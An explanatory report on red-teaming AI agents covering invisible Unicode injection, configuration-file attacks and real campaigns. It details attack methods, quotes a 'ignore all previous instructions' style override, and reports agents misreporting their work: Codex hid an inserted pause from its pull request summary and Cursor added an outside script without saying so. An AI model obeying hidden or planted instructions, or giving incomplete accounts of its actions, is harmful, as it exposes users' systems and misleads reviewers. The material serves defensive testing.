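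OpenAI's test of a vending machine shows what testing a whole system can add. The machine's AI agent talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practice on. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals against the real machine: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The attack used false metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Testing the model alone would not have shown how this business handled messages from administrators.

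### Configuration files treated as trusted

GPT-Red's rules show why a sophisticated attacker might never test configuration injection. In coding tasks, the attacker can change selected local files before the defending agent reads them, but it can't change privileged files, such as a user's AGENTS.md (Wallace and colleagues' example). The rules also prohibit changing how a tool works, although the attacker may alter the content a tool returns.

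It makes sense to limit which parts of the defender's input an attacker can rewrite, because an attacker without limits might earn its reward in ways that no real attacker could use. For example, someone who controls one web page can't normally change the search tool that finds it. If GPT-Red learned to rely on that kind of access, OpenAI would train its models against unrealistic attacks.

The assumption holds if only the user can edit AGENTS.md, but not if a developer downloads a stranger's project and the agent loads the instruction file inside it. The agent can therefore treat a file as privileged even though an attacker can write to it. A company that adopts OpenAI's rules for its own tests would need to check who can edit each file.

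The way a company divides responsibilities may also produce this gap, but the evidence is weaker. For example, one team might run a coding assistant while another maintains the shared instruction files and an outside supplier provides the tools. A red team hired by the first team may not have permission to test the rest. Rules of engagement can exclude such parts, but none of the studies discussed here measures how often they do. Majumdar and colleagues cite a finding that most AI experts fail to consider insider risks. An employee who can edit a shared instruction file could attack the assistant without access to its software.

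### Testers and graders without the languages

Testing in another language requires someone to write the attack and someone or something to judge the answer. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most red teamers employed by AI companies have limited linguistic and sociocultural proficiency. This supports a shortage of language skills as a cause of languages being left out of test plans, but only indirectly, because it doesn't show which plans dropped a language because no tester spoke it.

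Companies can bring in outside testers to fill the gap. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats who is on the team as one of the main decisions in planning an external test. If the planners don't consider language at that stage, the languages tested will probably depend on which ones the team happens to speak.

An example from OpenAI shows how graders can fail. In one training task, the model was told not to use emojis, symbols or pictograms, and a program checked its answers. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this. The recorded success is therefore weak evidence of how well the model resists attack. A team that saw many such results might reasonably stop testing in Chinese until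 it had a better grader.

Pillar Security's *Limited Foreign Language Red Teaming*, another entry in the SAIL catalogue, warns that testing in one language can miss weaknesses in others. It advises teams to choose languages based on their users and known threats. Like Pillar's other entry, it describes a risk without measuring it.

### Standards that leave the details open

General wording in standards may allow these omissions to continue. Majumdar and colleagues quote the section on red-team exercises in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. The section calls for "comprehensive assessments that reflect real-world conditions". An assessor could argue that this requires testing a shopping assistant in Portuguese if it has customers in Brazil. But the quoted wording doesn't mention languages, invisible characters or instruction files, so it doesn't prompt a team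 that has never considered them to do so.

More detailed guidance can have the same effect if a hurried team treats its examples as a checklist. This could happen with the OWASP AI Exchange list of entry points described earlier.

Pillar links its entries to several standards. For instance, it connects incomplete coverage to Article 9(2) of the EU AI Act and single-language testing to two parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. These links show where Pillar thinks the tests would fit, but they don't prove that the standards require them.

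So the role of standards is plausible but unproven. Stricter wording might lead more teams to run the tests, or just to run one token test in French to meet the requirement.

### The case for a narrow plan

A team may also leave these attacks out because it has decided to spend its time elsewhere, and there are reasonable arguments for doing so.

Testing takes money and time. Damianakis and Psounis did not attack the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because hundreds of attempts per scenario with four attackers would have exceeded their budget. Wang and colleagues estimate that training PIMiner cost about $20 in fees for the target models, assuming the user already paid for a subscription to run the attacker. For attackers trained with reinforcement learning, they estimate the same fees at more than $100 for a target such as GPT-5. Large companies face limits too. VentureBeat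 reports that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to fix problems in its own evaluation software.

Real attackers may also use simple methods. Majumdar and colleagues cite research which found that real attacks are less sophisticated than those in academic papers. So a small company might sensibly begin with the plain-text attacks it expects to see most often.

The best argument for testing fewer techniques in more depth is that some weaknesses appear only after a long search. During training, GPT-Red began with simple orders to ignore earlier instructions and only later produced more complex attacks, such as text that imitates the defending model's own reasoning. In one of OpenAI's hard tests, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of such attacks, whereas GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. A team that tried each of a thousand techniques twice might have missed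 this weakness.

These arguments support spending most of the budget on likely attacks, but not all of it. Suppose a team uses 400 attempts on plain English attacks. It has a 98.2% chance of finding a weakness that works once in a hundred attempts. Using only 360 lowers that chance to 97.3% and leaves 20 attempts for invisible characters and 20 for a second language. If either had a weakness that worked once in ten attempts, the team would have an 88% chance of finding it.

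The example assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker that learns from each failure gets more out of a long search, and Wallace and colleagues found that sequential attempts beat independent ones with the same budget. The loss from moving 40 attempts could therefore be larger than the example suggests, but it would have to be much larger to justify making no attempts on the other two kinds of attack.

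The argument from realistic threats also weakens as models improve. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. When familiar attacks stop working, a real attacker has more reason to change the form or route of an attack, and the developer will learn little from testing another thousand familiar ones. In the competition described earlier, people who faced working defences often disguised their text.

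Narrow testing can also lead to narrow defences, because developers train models on the attacks that their red teams find. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of SecAlign, a defence whose developers trained a model on two simple kinds of attack. The developers reported that the model also resisted stronger, unfamiliar attacks, but adaptive attackers later broke SecAlign's successor.

How narrow a test plan can reasonably be depends on the system. A museum chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours and has no tools or project files doesn't need a test of AGENTS.md. It may still understand Polish or read characters that visitors can't see, even if the museum advertises it as an English service. The museum could decide that a bad answer would do too little harm to justify more tests. That decision would be much harder to defend for a coding agent that opens strangers' projects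 and can run commands.

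## Invisible characters and other altered text

A person, a filter and a model can each receive a different version of the same text. The person reads what appears on the screen, the filter checks whatever copy the surrounding software gives it, and the model receives a sequence of numbers that represent pieces of text. Evasion techniques exploit these differences.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested an assistant with a fake council web page about bin collections. The page listed a subscription at £52 and contained six planted instructions for AI assistants, including one to say that the subscription was free. One of the six was in a visible note, and the other five were hidden, for example in white text on a white background. The program that extracted the page's text dropped the two in an HTML comment and an image description, and passed the other four to the model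 as ordinary text. A person reading the page saw only the £52 price, but the model also received the instruction to call the subscription free.

People already hide text this way outside experiments. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* describes a Connecticut court filing from July 2026 with a message to AI models in tiny white type, and a study that found hidden prompt injections in roughly 1% of 196,682 résumés. Paz's *Poisoned Typeface* describes the reverse, in which a custom font can show readers text that an assistant never receives. It reports that none of 11 assistants recognised the danger in December 2025.

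White text becomes visible when a reader selects it with the mouse. Invisible characters are harder to notice because most software displays nothing for them.

### From bytes to screen, and from bytes to tokens

Unicode, the standard that almost all software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point. The letter L is U+004C. Unicode also has tag characters, which include an invisible counterpart for each basic letter, digit and punctuation mark. The tag version of L is U+E004C.

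Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* provides a harmless example, a file containing the words "Language Log" in tag characters between a pair of square brackets. The file has 14 characters, not counting the final line break. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, each bracket takes one byte and each of the 12 tag characters takes four, for a total of 50 bytes.

To display the file, a browser turns the bytes back into code points and looks for a shape to draw for each one. It normally draws nothing for tag characters, so the reader sees only []. But some of the blog's readers saw accented letters and symbols between the brackets, because their browsers had guessed the wrong encoding. On one Mac, Safari showed nothing between the brackets but drew the two brackets at slightly different heights.

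Whether a character is invisible therefore depends partly on the software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested how 235 control and format characters display in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It found 130 that had no visible effect in any of the three, and warns that some of these may show up in other programs.

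The model processes the stored text, not the displayed version. A tokenizer first divides this text into tokens, such as words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. A common word may be a single token, but a rare character often takes several. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) examined 256 invisible characters called variation selectors and found that, with many tokenizers, more than 90% of them became four tokens each. Most variation selectors take up four bytes, so these tokenizers probably give each byte its own token. If they treat tag characters the same way, the hidden words in the Language Log file become 48 tokens. A short message with a surprisingly high token count may therefore contain hidden text.

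A model can read tag characters only if it has learned what they stand for. In the Embrace The Red blog post *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, security researcher Johann Rehberger suggests that models learned this from examples in their training data.

### The main families

Invisible characters have ordinary uses, which Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains in detail.

| Family | Ordinary use | Possible misuse |
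|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | Some flag emoji, such as the flag of Wales | Spelling out a hidden message |
| Zero-width characters | Joining or separating letters in Persian and Indic scripts; marking line breaks in Thai and Khmer; combining emoji | Carrying a hidden message, or breaking up a word that a filter looks for |
| Variation selectors | Choosing between versions of a character, such as a plain or a colour emoji | Adding hidden data after a visible character |
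| Direction controls | Mixing right-to-left scripts such as Arabic with left-to-right ones | Showing text in a different order from the one in the file |

Unicode introduced tag characters to label the language of a passage, then deprecated them in version 5.1 because this use proved complicated and unnecessary. Versions 8.0 and 9.0 brought almost all of them back for use in emoji. The Welsh flag emoji, for example, is a black flag followed by tag characters that spell a code for Wales. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) still calls the whole block deprecated, but according to the Unicode Consortium, only one character still is.

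### Discovery and later tests

Cisco's *Understanding and mitigating Unicode tag prompt injection* dates the discovery of tag-character injection to 11 January 2024, when the security researcher Riley Goodside posted a demonstration. He pasted harmless-looking text into ChatGPT, and a hidden instruction in the text made ChatGPT create an image with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

Systems often ask a person to approve an action, but Rehberger pointed out that someone who can't see hidden text may approve the action without knowing what the text contains. He also noted that a model can write invisible characters in its own replies, which could carry private data out of a conversation. Embrace The Red therefore recommends filtering both a model's input and its output. Later in 2024, Rehberger showed that hidden text in links could leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft fixed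 the flaw.

Android Authority reports that in later tests, the researcher Viktor Markopoulos found Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok susceptible to tag characters, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude had protections. Google declined to fix the problem in Gemini because it regarded the attack as social engineering, according to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*.

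Markopoulos's employer, the security company FireTail, then tried text hidden in emoji. In FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026), the attack worked on Gemini and, on the second attempt, on Grok, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. DeepSeek resisted this attack but had failed against another kind of hidden text, so a test plan should list each kind separately. FireTail reports only whether the attack worked on each assistant, not how often.

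Invisible characters in real traffic don't prove that someone is attacking an AI system. Microsoft (2026) describes a phishing campaign that used tag characters to disguise words from email filters, and the messages its researchers examined contained no hidden instructions for AI.

### Other ways to alter text

Invisible characters are only one kind of evasion technique.

| Alteration | Example | What a person sees |
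|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | A Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a" | Text that looks normal |
| Encoding | Base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols | An unreadable string |
| Splitting | Spaces or punctuation inside a word | Odd but readable text |
| Rewording | "Leave out the cost" for "omit the price" | Ordinary text |

A defence against one of these techniques may not work against another. Someone reviewing emails would notice a long base64 string but not an invisible tag character. A program that deletes invisible characters would not remove the base64 string, and neither would detect a reworded sentence. Translating a request can also hide it from a filter that works mainly in English.

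Because the benchmarks described earlier contain little disguised text, a team will probably have to write most of these tests itself.

### The Reverse CAPTCHA study

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve and machines supposedly can't. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) reversed this by giving models instructions that people can't see.

The test used 30 trivia questions, each with a hidden instruction to reply with a word other than the correct answer. The instruction was in the user's message, between the first and second words of the question. Graves encoded it in two ways, one using a single tag character for each letter and the other using eight binary digits for each letter, written with two kinds of zero-width character. A 12-character instruction therefore became 12 tag characters or 96 zero-width characters.

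The models received one of four levels of help:

- no hint that the message contained hidden text
- a statement in the system prompt that certain code points were present and encoded an instruction
- full rules for decoding the text
- the same full rules, with a hidden instruction that told the model to ignore all previous instructions

Each question had nine versions, one for each combination of two encodings and four hint levels, plus a control with no hidden text, which made 270 cases. Graves ran them on GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without a tool for running Python code. Most conditions had 90 runs for each model and tool setting, and the study produced 8,308 graded outputs in total.

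A program graded the replies. It counted a reply as compliant only if the reply contained the hidden answer and not the visible one, and it put replies with both answers in a separate category.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Zero-width characters | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
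| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

The first two columns of figures combine both encodings, and the last two combine the runs with and without tools. All four cover every hint level.

Access to Python greatly increased compliance for every model except GPT-4o-mini, which rarely complied in any setting. With Python, a model can write a short program to decode the hidden letters instead of having to work them out from its tokens. Graves found such programs in many of the compliant replies.

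Tools made little difference without a hint. Models followed the hidden instruction in at most 1.1% of replies when they had neither tools nor a hint, and in 0% to 11% when they had only tools. Giving models instructions for decoding the text raised compliance by up to 95 percentage points for a single combination of model and encoding. With tools, Claude Opus 4 followed the hidden instruction every time when the text was in tag characters and the model was given either the code-point hint or the full decoding rules.

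Compliance depended heavily on the encoding, which the averages don't show. With tools and either of those hints, GPT-5.2 complied 69–70% of the time when the text was in zero-width characters but almost never when it was in tag characters. A team that tested GPT-5.2 only with tag characters would have concluded that it ignored hidden text. Graves suggests that the difference comes from the companies' tokenizers and training data but did not test this.

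The study also compared a plain hidden instruction with one that told the model to ignore everything before it. The more aggressive wording lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet. The comparison is uneven because the aggressive wording always came with full decoding rules, while the figures for the plain wording appear to include runs with weaker hints or none. Sonnet's increase may therefore come from the decoding rules. The decreases are more convincing evidence of the wording's effect, since they happened despite the extra help.

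Grading adds some uncertainty. On the control questions, which had no hidden text, the models scored between 62% and 90%, and Haiku's score fell from 82% to 62% when it had tools. Graves attributes the drop to the grading program misreading long replies, not to missing knowledge. The program may have misread some compliant replies too.

### What a trivia test can't show

The highest rates require a hint in the system prompt, which someone who only writes a web page or an email can't normally change. Graves therefore treats the runs with hints as a measure of what models can decode, and the runs without hints as a measure of what they do on their own. An attacker who can edit a tool description or a rules file might also be able to supply the hint.

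Replying with the wrong trivia answer also does no harm, so a model has little reason to refuse. The study doesn't show whether the same model would delete a file or send a private document because of hidden text. It also put the hidden text in the user's message, where a model might reasonably follow instructions, rather than in a search result or an email. Real agents handle much longer inputs over many steps, and the products around them may remove invisible characters before the model receives them. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study and may behave differently.

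If a model never complies in 90 attempts, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That rate might be acceptable for a quiz but not for an agent that reads thousands of emails a day.

### Removing invisible characters

The simplest defence is to delete every character in a given range of code points before the text reaches the model. This works well for tag characters because they have few ordinary uses. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* provides code for this and accepts that the flags of England, Scotland and Wales will turn into plain black flags.

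When Microsoft searched emails for tag characters, the first version of its search raised an alert for any character in the range, including those in the three flags. After the researchers made an exception for the flags, most of the remaining matches were harmless leftovers from email security systems or messages from people testing the technique. A filter can use the same exception to keep the flags and remove all other tag characters.

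In Java, deleting tag characters once can leave fragments that join to form new ones, so AWS repeats the process until the text stops changing. The model also has to receive the cleaned copy. If a guardrail removes invisible characters only from its own copy, it may approve the message and let the original through to the model with a hidden instruction still in it.

#### Why standard normalisation doesn't help

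Many programs already apply Unicode normalisation, which converts different ways of writing the same text into one standard form. For example, software can store é as a single character or as an e followed by an accent. Normalisation makes the two match, so a search for "café" finds both.

Normalisation doesn't remove tag characters, because they aren't alternative forms of other characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Conformance* says that a program claiming to preserve a text's meaning may replace characters only with their exact equivalents, and that deleting characters counts as changing the text. A stronger form of normalisation also replaces some variants, such as extra-wide letters, with ordinary ones, but it still leaves tag characters, variation selectors and Cyrillic look-alikes in place.

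Microsoft's advice to "normalize before you match" can mislead developers. Microsoft uses "normalize" to mean stripping out or replacing invisible characters, but calling a standard normalisation function leaves the hidden text in place.

#### Why deleting all zero-width characters causes damage

Many languages depend on zero-width characters. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner to stop two letters from connecting, for example between a verb's prefix and stem, and the word looks wrong without it. In Indic scripts, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner select different forms of a group of consonants. The Unicode Consortium warns that removing all of these characters can erase distinctions that matter to readers.

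Deleting zero-width joiners would also split some family emoji into a row of separate people, because the joiners hold the figures together. Deleting direction controls can scramble a sentence that mixes Hebrew and English, especially if a filter removes only one of a matching pair.

Graves therefore recommends removing the patterns that encoding schemes produce rather than whole categories of characters. A single non-joiner in a Persian word is normal, but 96 zero-width characters in a row in an English sentence almost certainly aren't. This kind of filter does less damage but may miss a scheme that the filter's designers didn't anticipate.

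A filter that covers only control and format characters will miss variation selectors, which Unicode classifies as combining marks, like accents.

#### Other defences

Another approach is to compare the stored text with what a person would see. Microsoft's email filter can take a picture of a message and extract the visible words. This avoids the problem of invisible characters and would help with white text and deceptive fonts, but it takes more computing power than deleting a range of characters.

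Graves also suggests training models not to follow hidden instructions and flagging code that an agent writes to decode them. Flagging such code could cause false alarms for a coding agent, since programmers have ordinary reasons to write code that converts characters.

None of this stops an injection in plain text, so AWS recommends character removal as one defence among several.

### Testing for hidden text

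A sound test compares three versions of the same document. The first contains a harmless instruction in visible text, the second contains the same instruction in invisible characters, and the third contains no instruction. For an assistant that summarises hotel reviews, the instruction could be to end the summary with the word "teapot".

The version without the instruction shows whether the word would have appeared anyway. If it does, the team needs a more unusual word. The visible version shows whether the assistant follows instructions in reviews at all, which helps the team interpret the result for the hidden version.

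| Visible instruction | Hidden instruction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | Followed | The hidden text reached the model, and the model obeyed it |
| Followed | Not followed | The software removed the hidden text, or the model couldn't read it or ignored it |
| Not followed | Followed | A defence caught the visible version but missed the hidden one |
| Not followed | Not followed | The system resists instructions from this source, whether or not the hidden text reached the model |

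The team should run each version repeatedly and compare the rates. If the word appears in 18 of 20 summaries with the visible instruction, 5 of 20 with the hidden one and none without either, the hidden instruction is reaching the model, though it works less often than the visible one.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a similar test with two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical. One version had an extra problem that readers couldn't see. Claude and Codex both detected something odd about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway. Their mathematics was correct, so a grader that checked only for wrong answers would have missed the failure.

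#### Logging each step

The results in the second and fourth rows of the table each have more than one possible explanation. To determine which is correct, the team needs to record the text after it is extracted from the file, after each filter and as the model finally receives it. The log should list code points, because an ordinary log viewer may not display the hidden characters. In Saxton's test, the text extractor removed two of the instructions before they reached the model, so those two results were not evidence that the model had resisted them.

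It matters which component removed the text. If the extractor did it by accident, a software update or a new file format could let the next hidden instruction through. If nothing removed it and the model ignored it, the product relies on the model alone.

#### Covering the entry points

The team should repeat the test through every entry point, since the chat box might remove tag characters while the part of the system that reads uploaded PDFs leaves them in. Language Log notes that the blogging software WordPress appears to delete tag characters from the text it stores, so a tester who hid an instruction in tag characters on a WordPress page might conclude that the agent had resisted it when the agent had never received it.

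Each entry point needs a test with each relevant family of characters, and agents that can run code need tests with that ability switched on. Tests without decoding hints are closer to what the author of a web page or email can do. Adding a hint helps show whether the model can read the hidden text at all.

The same tests should include ordinary text that a filter might damage, such as a Persian sentence, a Hindi paragraph, the Welsh flag emoji and a family emoji. If any of these comes out changed, the log will show which component needs a narrower rule.

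## Configuration injection

An attacker who can change the files an AI agent loads during set-up may not need invisible characters or any other disguise. Those files normally contain instructions for the agent, and the software around it may run commands from them without involving the model.

### What loads before the user types

Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and the rules files of the code editor Cursor, hold guidance for coding agents in ordinary language, such as a request to write a test for every new function. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026), AGENTS.md files load before the agent starts work, stay in force for the whole session and count as trusted instructions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* adds that these files can be anywhere in the container where Codex works.

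Settings files control the software around the model. Some contain hooks, which are commands that the software runs at fixed moments, such as the start of a session. A hook might check that a developer has the right version of a programming language. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) explains that teams store hooks in a project so that everyone working on it has the same environment.

Tool descriptions come from MCP servers, and the model reads them to work out what each tool does. A currency converter's description should list an amount and two currencies as inputs, but the server's author could also add an instruction to include the user's latest email in the request. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, a guide for developers, lists rogue MCP servers alongside rules files and pull requests (proposed changes to a project) as routes for indirect injection.

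### Steering the model and running a program

An attacker who wants to run a script on a developer's computer can add a line to an instruction file that presents the script as a necessary part of set-up. The model reads the line and might run the script, ask the developer or refuse. The attacker can instead add a hook, which makes the surrounding software run the script when a session starts, without any decision by the model.

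Training a model to resist injections can help with the instruction file but not with the hook. Banning hooks doesn't address the instruction file, which the model still reads. Fogel therefore treats the two as separate problems that need separate controls.

An attacker can also use a single hook both to run a program and to give the model instructions, because Claude Code adds the output of a start-of-session hook to the model's input. Fogel considers the instructions less reliable than the program. Claude Code labels the added text, and the model may tell the user about anything that looks like a fake system command instead of obeying it.

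Some settings do harm without running a program or steering the model, for example by changing the address the software sends its requests to.

Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) argues that attackers like configuration files because the developer trusts them, the editor runs them automatically and the model treats them as authoritative. This describes the category well, but few individual files have all three properties. A Cursor rule is text for the model to read, while an automatic task in the code editor VS Code can run without any model. A test plan should therefore list each type of file separately and note whether the model or the software acts on it.

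### Why chat-box tests miss both

Testing that begins with typing into the chat box starts too late, because the software has already run any start-of-session hooks and added the instruction files to the model's input. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes hooks in Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, that run a malicious program before the developer types a prompt.

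Pasting a hostile rules file into the chat box is not equivalent to loading it as configuration, because the text arrives as the user's own request, which the agent may be right to follow. An agent that refuses the pasted text might still obey it in a file that it treats as project guidance. A hook pasted into the chat box doesn't run, because it is only text there.

Even if 10,000 attacks typed into a coding agent all fail, the product might still run an attacker's program whenever someone opens a project with a malicious configuration file.

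### How a planted file arrives and stays

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) lists three ways a malicious configuration file can reach a project: rules files shared in forums, pull requests to popular projects, and project templates. A malicious dependency (outside code that a project uses) can also write a file when it runs. An attacker with a developer's stolen access token can add files to a project directly.

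Malware already on a computer can also change the developer's personal settings. Tenable describes a worm (a self-spreading program) that searched the home folder for AI coding tool settings. It added its own hook after any existing ones, so the developer's hooks kept working and nothing appeared broken.

Once the file is in place, it can take effect at times other than the start of a new session. According to Fogel, Claude Code's start-of-session event also occurs when a user resumes or clears a conversation, and after the software shortens a long one to save space.

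A hook runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read, change or delete anything the developer's account can. Text in an instruction file has less direct power, because it has an effect only if the model follows it, and the model can act only through its tools. But the text still carries more authority with the model than a web page or an email that the agent happens to read.

A poisoned rules file affects every later session for everyone who works on the project, and Karliner notes that it often survives in copies of the project. The file may also remain after the software that planted it is removed.

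Attackers can also exploit a user's earlier approval. VS Code and Claude Code both ask whether the user trusts a folder. If a tool remembers the answer, an attacker can later add a hook to a folder that was harmless when the user approved it. MCP servers pose a similar problem because they can change their list of tools during a conversation. A team has to find out whether its product asks for approval again after such a change.

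### The Rules File Backdoor

In March 2025, Pillar Security published an attack on Cursor and GitHub Copilot called the Rules File Backdoor. The visible instruction to the assistant in the rules file was to follow good practice for web pages, according to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*. Invisible characters in the same file held a second instruction, to add a script from an outside website.

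The researchers then asked Cursor for a simple web page. Cursor generated a page that contained the script but didn't mention the script in its reply. The attack also worked in Copilot. GitHub's pull request review page didn't display the hidden characters, so a project maintainer could have approved the file without seeing the instruction.

The attack Karliner calls virtually invisible hid only the instruction. A developer who read the finished page's code could have found the script. The post shows that the attack can work but gives no success rate. Pillar also sells protection for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

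Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to that view after Pillar sent a further demonstration. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning helps people who view the file there, but does much less for someone who downloads a template and opens it in an editor. It has no effect on instructions in plain text.

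### A file that appears during the task

NVIDIA's red team found that a hostile instruction file can appear after a developer has inspected the project. The team wrote a malicious library and a small program that used it and printed a greeting. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting.

During the build, the library detected that it was running in a Codex environment and wrote its own AGENTS.md. Codex followed the file's instructions, adding a five-minute pause to the program and leaving it out of the pull request summary. In the code NVIDIA published, the program still prints the old greeting, so Codex hadn't done what the developer asked either. Codex had no internet access during the test, so cutting off the network doesn't prevent this kind of sabotage.

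NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk already posed by a malicious dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. A library that can write AGENTS.md can already run code in the same environment, and could do damage without the agent. The attack also lets a harmful change arrive in a pull request from a tool the team trusts, with a misleading summary.

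Testers also need to consider the mode in which the agent runs. Backslash Security attacked the command-line version of Codex through an instruction file. It reports that a patch now blocks the text it used, but that the safety checks still depend on the mode. It advises against using the unattended mode on projects that other people wrote.

### Code that ran before the user agreed

Three flaws in Claude Code took effect before the user had agreed to trust a project. Each has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which the security industry uses to identify publicly known flaws.

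The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), describes a bug in the trust prompt of Claude Code versions before 1.0.111. The bug let Claude Code run a project's code before the user had accepted the prompt. The attack worked only if the user started Claude Code in an untrusted folder. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records a similar flaw that affected people with recent versions of Yarn, a tool for installing JavaScript packages.

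The third flaw could be exploited without running any of the project's code. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, explains that a project's settings file could change where Claude Code sent its requests. Claude Code read the file and contacted the new address before showing the trust prompt, so an attacker could obtain the user's API key, which works like a password for a paid programming service. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it as medium severity.

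When the records for CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 appeared, their assessments listed no known exploitation. Users with automatic updates received the fixes, but a company that updates manually could still have an old version, so a red team should record the exact version it tested.

A safer model would not have prevented any of these flaws. A tester could have found them by opening a prepared project and watching what happened before answering the prompt.

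### TrapDoor

The campaign that the security company Socket tracks as TrapDoor began in May 2026. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* counts 34 malicious packages in three public code registries, npm, PyPI and Crates.io. The packages stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Phoenix reports 384 versions, although its figures for the three registries add up to 351. TechNadu's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Attack Targets npm, PyPI, and Crates.io, Steals Credentials, Crypto* gives 384 as the count of "versions and artifacts", which may explain the difference.

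The attackers also used instruction files for AI agents. Phoenix found hidden text in Cursor rules and CLAUDE.md files, and reports that the attackers sent pull requests to AI projects, including LangChain. According to the security company Corgea, the attackers used some of these pull requests to try to add such files to the projects. Karliner had warned about this method 14 months earlier. The attempts are good evidence that criminals consider instruction files worth attacking, but they don't show how often an agent followed the hidden text.

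### Miasma

The Miasma worm relied mainly on settings that run programs. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that in June 2026 an attacker made the same six changes to five projects belonging to one developer, all within 49 seconds. One change added the malicious program, and the other five served only to start it.

| Tool | What starts the program | Who acts |
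|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A hook at the start of a session | The software |
| Gemini CLI | A hook at the start of a session | The software |
| VS Code | A task that runs when the folder opens | The software |
| npm | A replacement for the project's test command | The software, when someone runs the tests |
| Cursor | A rule that presents the program as part of set-up | The model |

The program stole access keys and used them to spread to other projects. An earlier version had targeted only Claude Code and VS Code. A search of GitHub found the planted hooks in 123 repositories, and SafeDep considers this a minimum because the search doesn't cover every branch. SafeDep suspects that the attacker used a stolen access token but has not confirmed how the attack began.

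SafeDep also writes that the program runs "with no further interaction" once a developer opens the folder in VS Code or Claude Code. This overstates the danger for a folder the user has never trusted. As Fogel explains, VS Code blocks automatic tasks in such folders, and an up-to-date Claude Code should show its own trust prompt. The claim does hold for a developer who has already trusted the folder, and for the automated systems that build and test code, where companies routinely turn such prompts off.

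#### The Microsoft repositories

On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. The evidence that all 73 were infected is weak, although some reports describe them that way. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, analyses one malicious change to Azure/durabletask, which added five files, altered no source code and was falsely dated to 2020. SafeDep's search also found the hooks in a second of the 73 repositories. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* calls the link between the worm and the wider shutdown circumstantial. Microsoft said it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*.

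The shutdown itself broke other companies' automated builds, because one of the disabled repositories contained a component they use to publish their software.

#### Cleaning up

Sources disagree on what to do after an infection. Tenable recommends replacing GitHub access tokens immediately after installing an untrusted package. Fogel warns that a later version of the worm, called Hades, can delete the user's files if a stolen token stops working. If a computer may have this version, it is safer to disconnect it and remove the malware's background services before cancelling the token.

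### When users can reasonably be responsible

There is a good case that users are responsible for the files they trust. A coding tool can't know which instructions a team wants its agent to follow. Projects contained scripts that run code long before AI agents existed, and anyone who downloads a stranger's project takes a risk. NVIDIA also warns that users can get into the habit of approving risky actions without reviewing them, so asking them to approve every action isn't a good answer.

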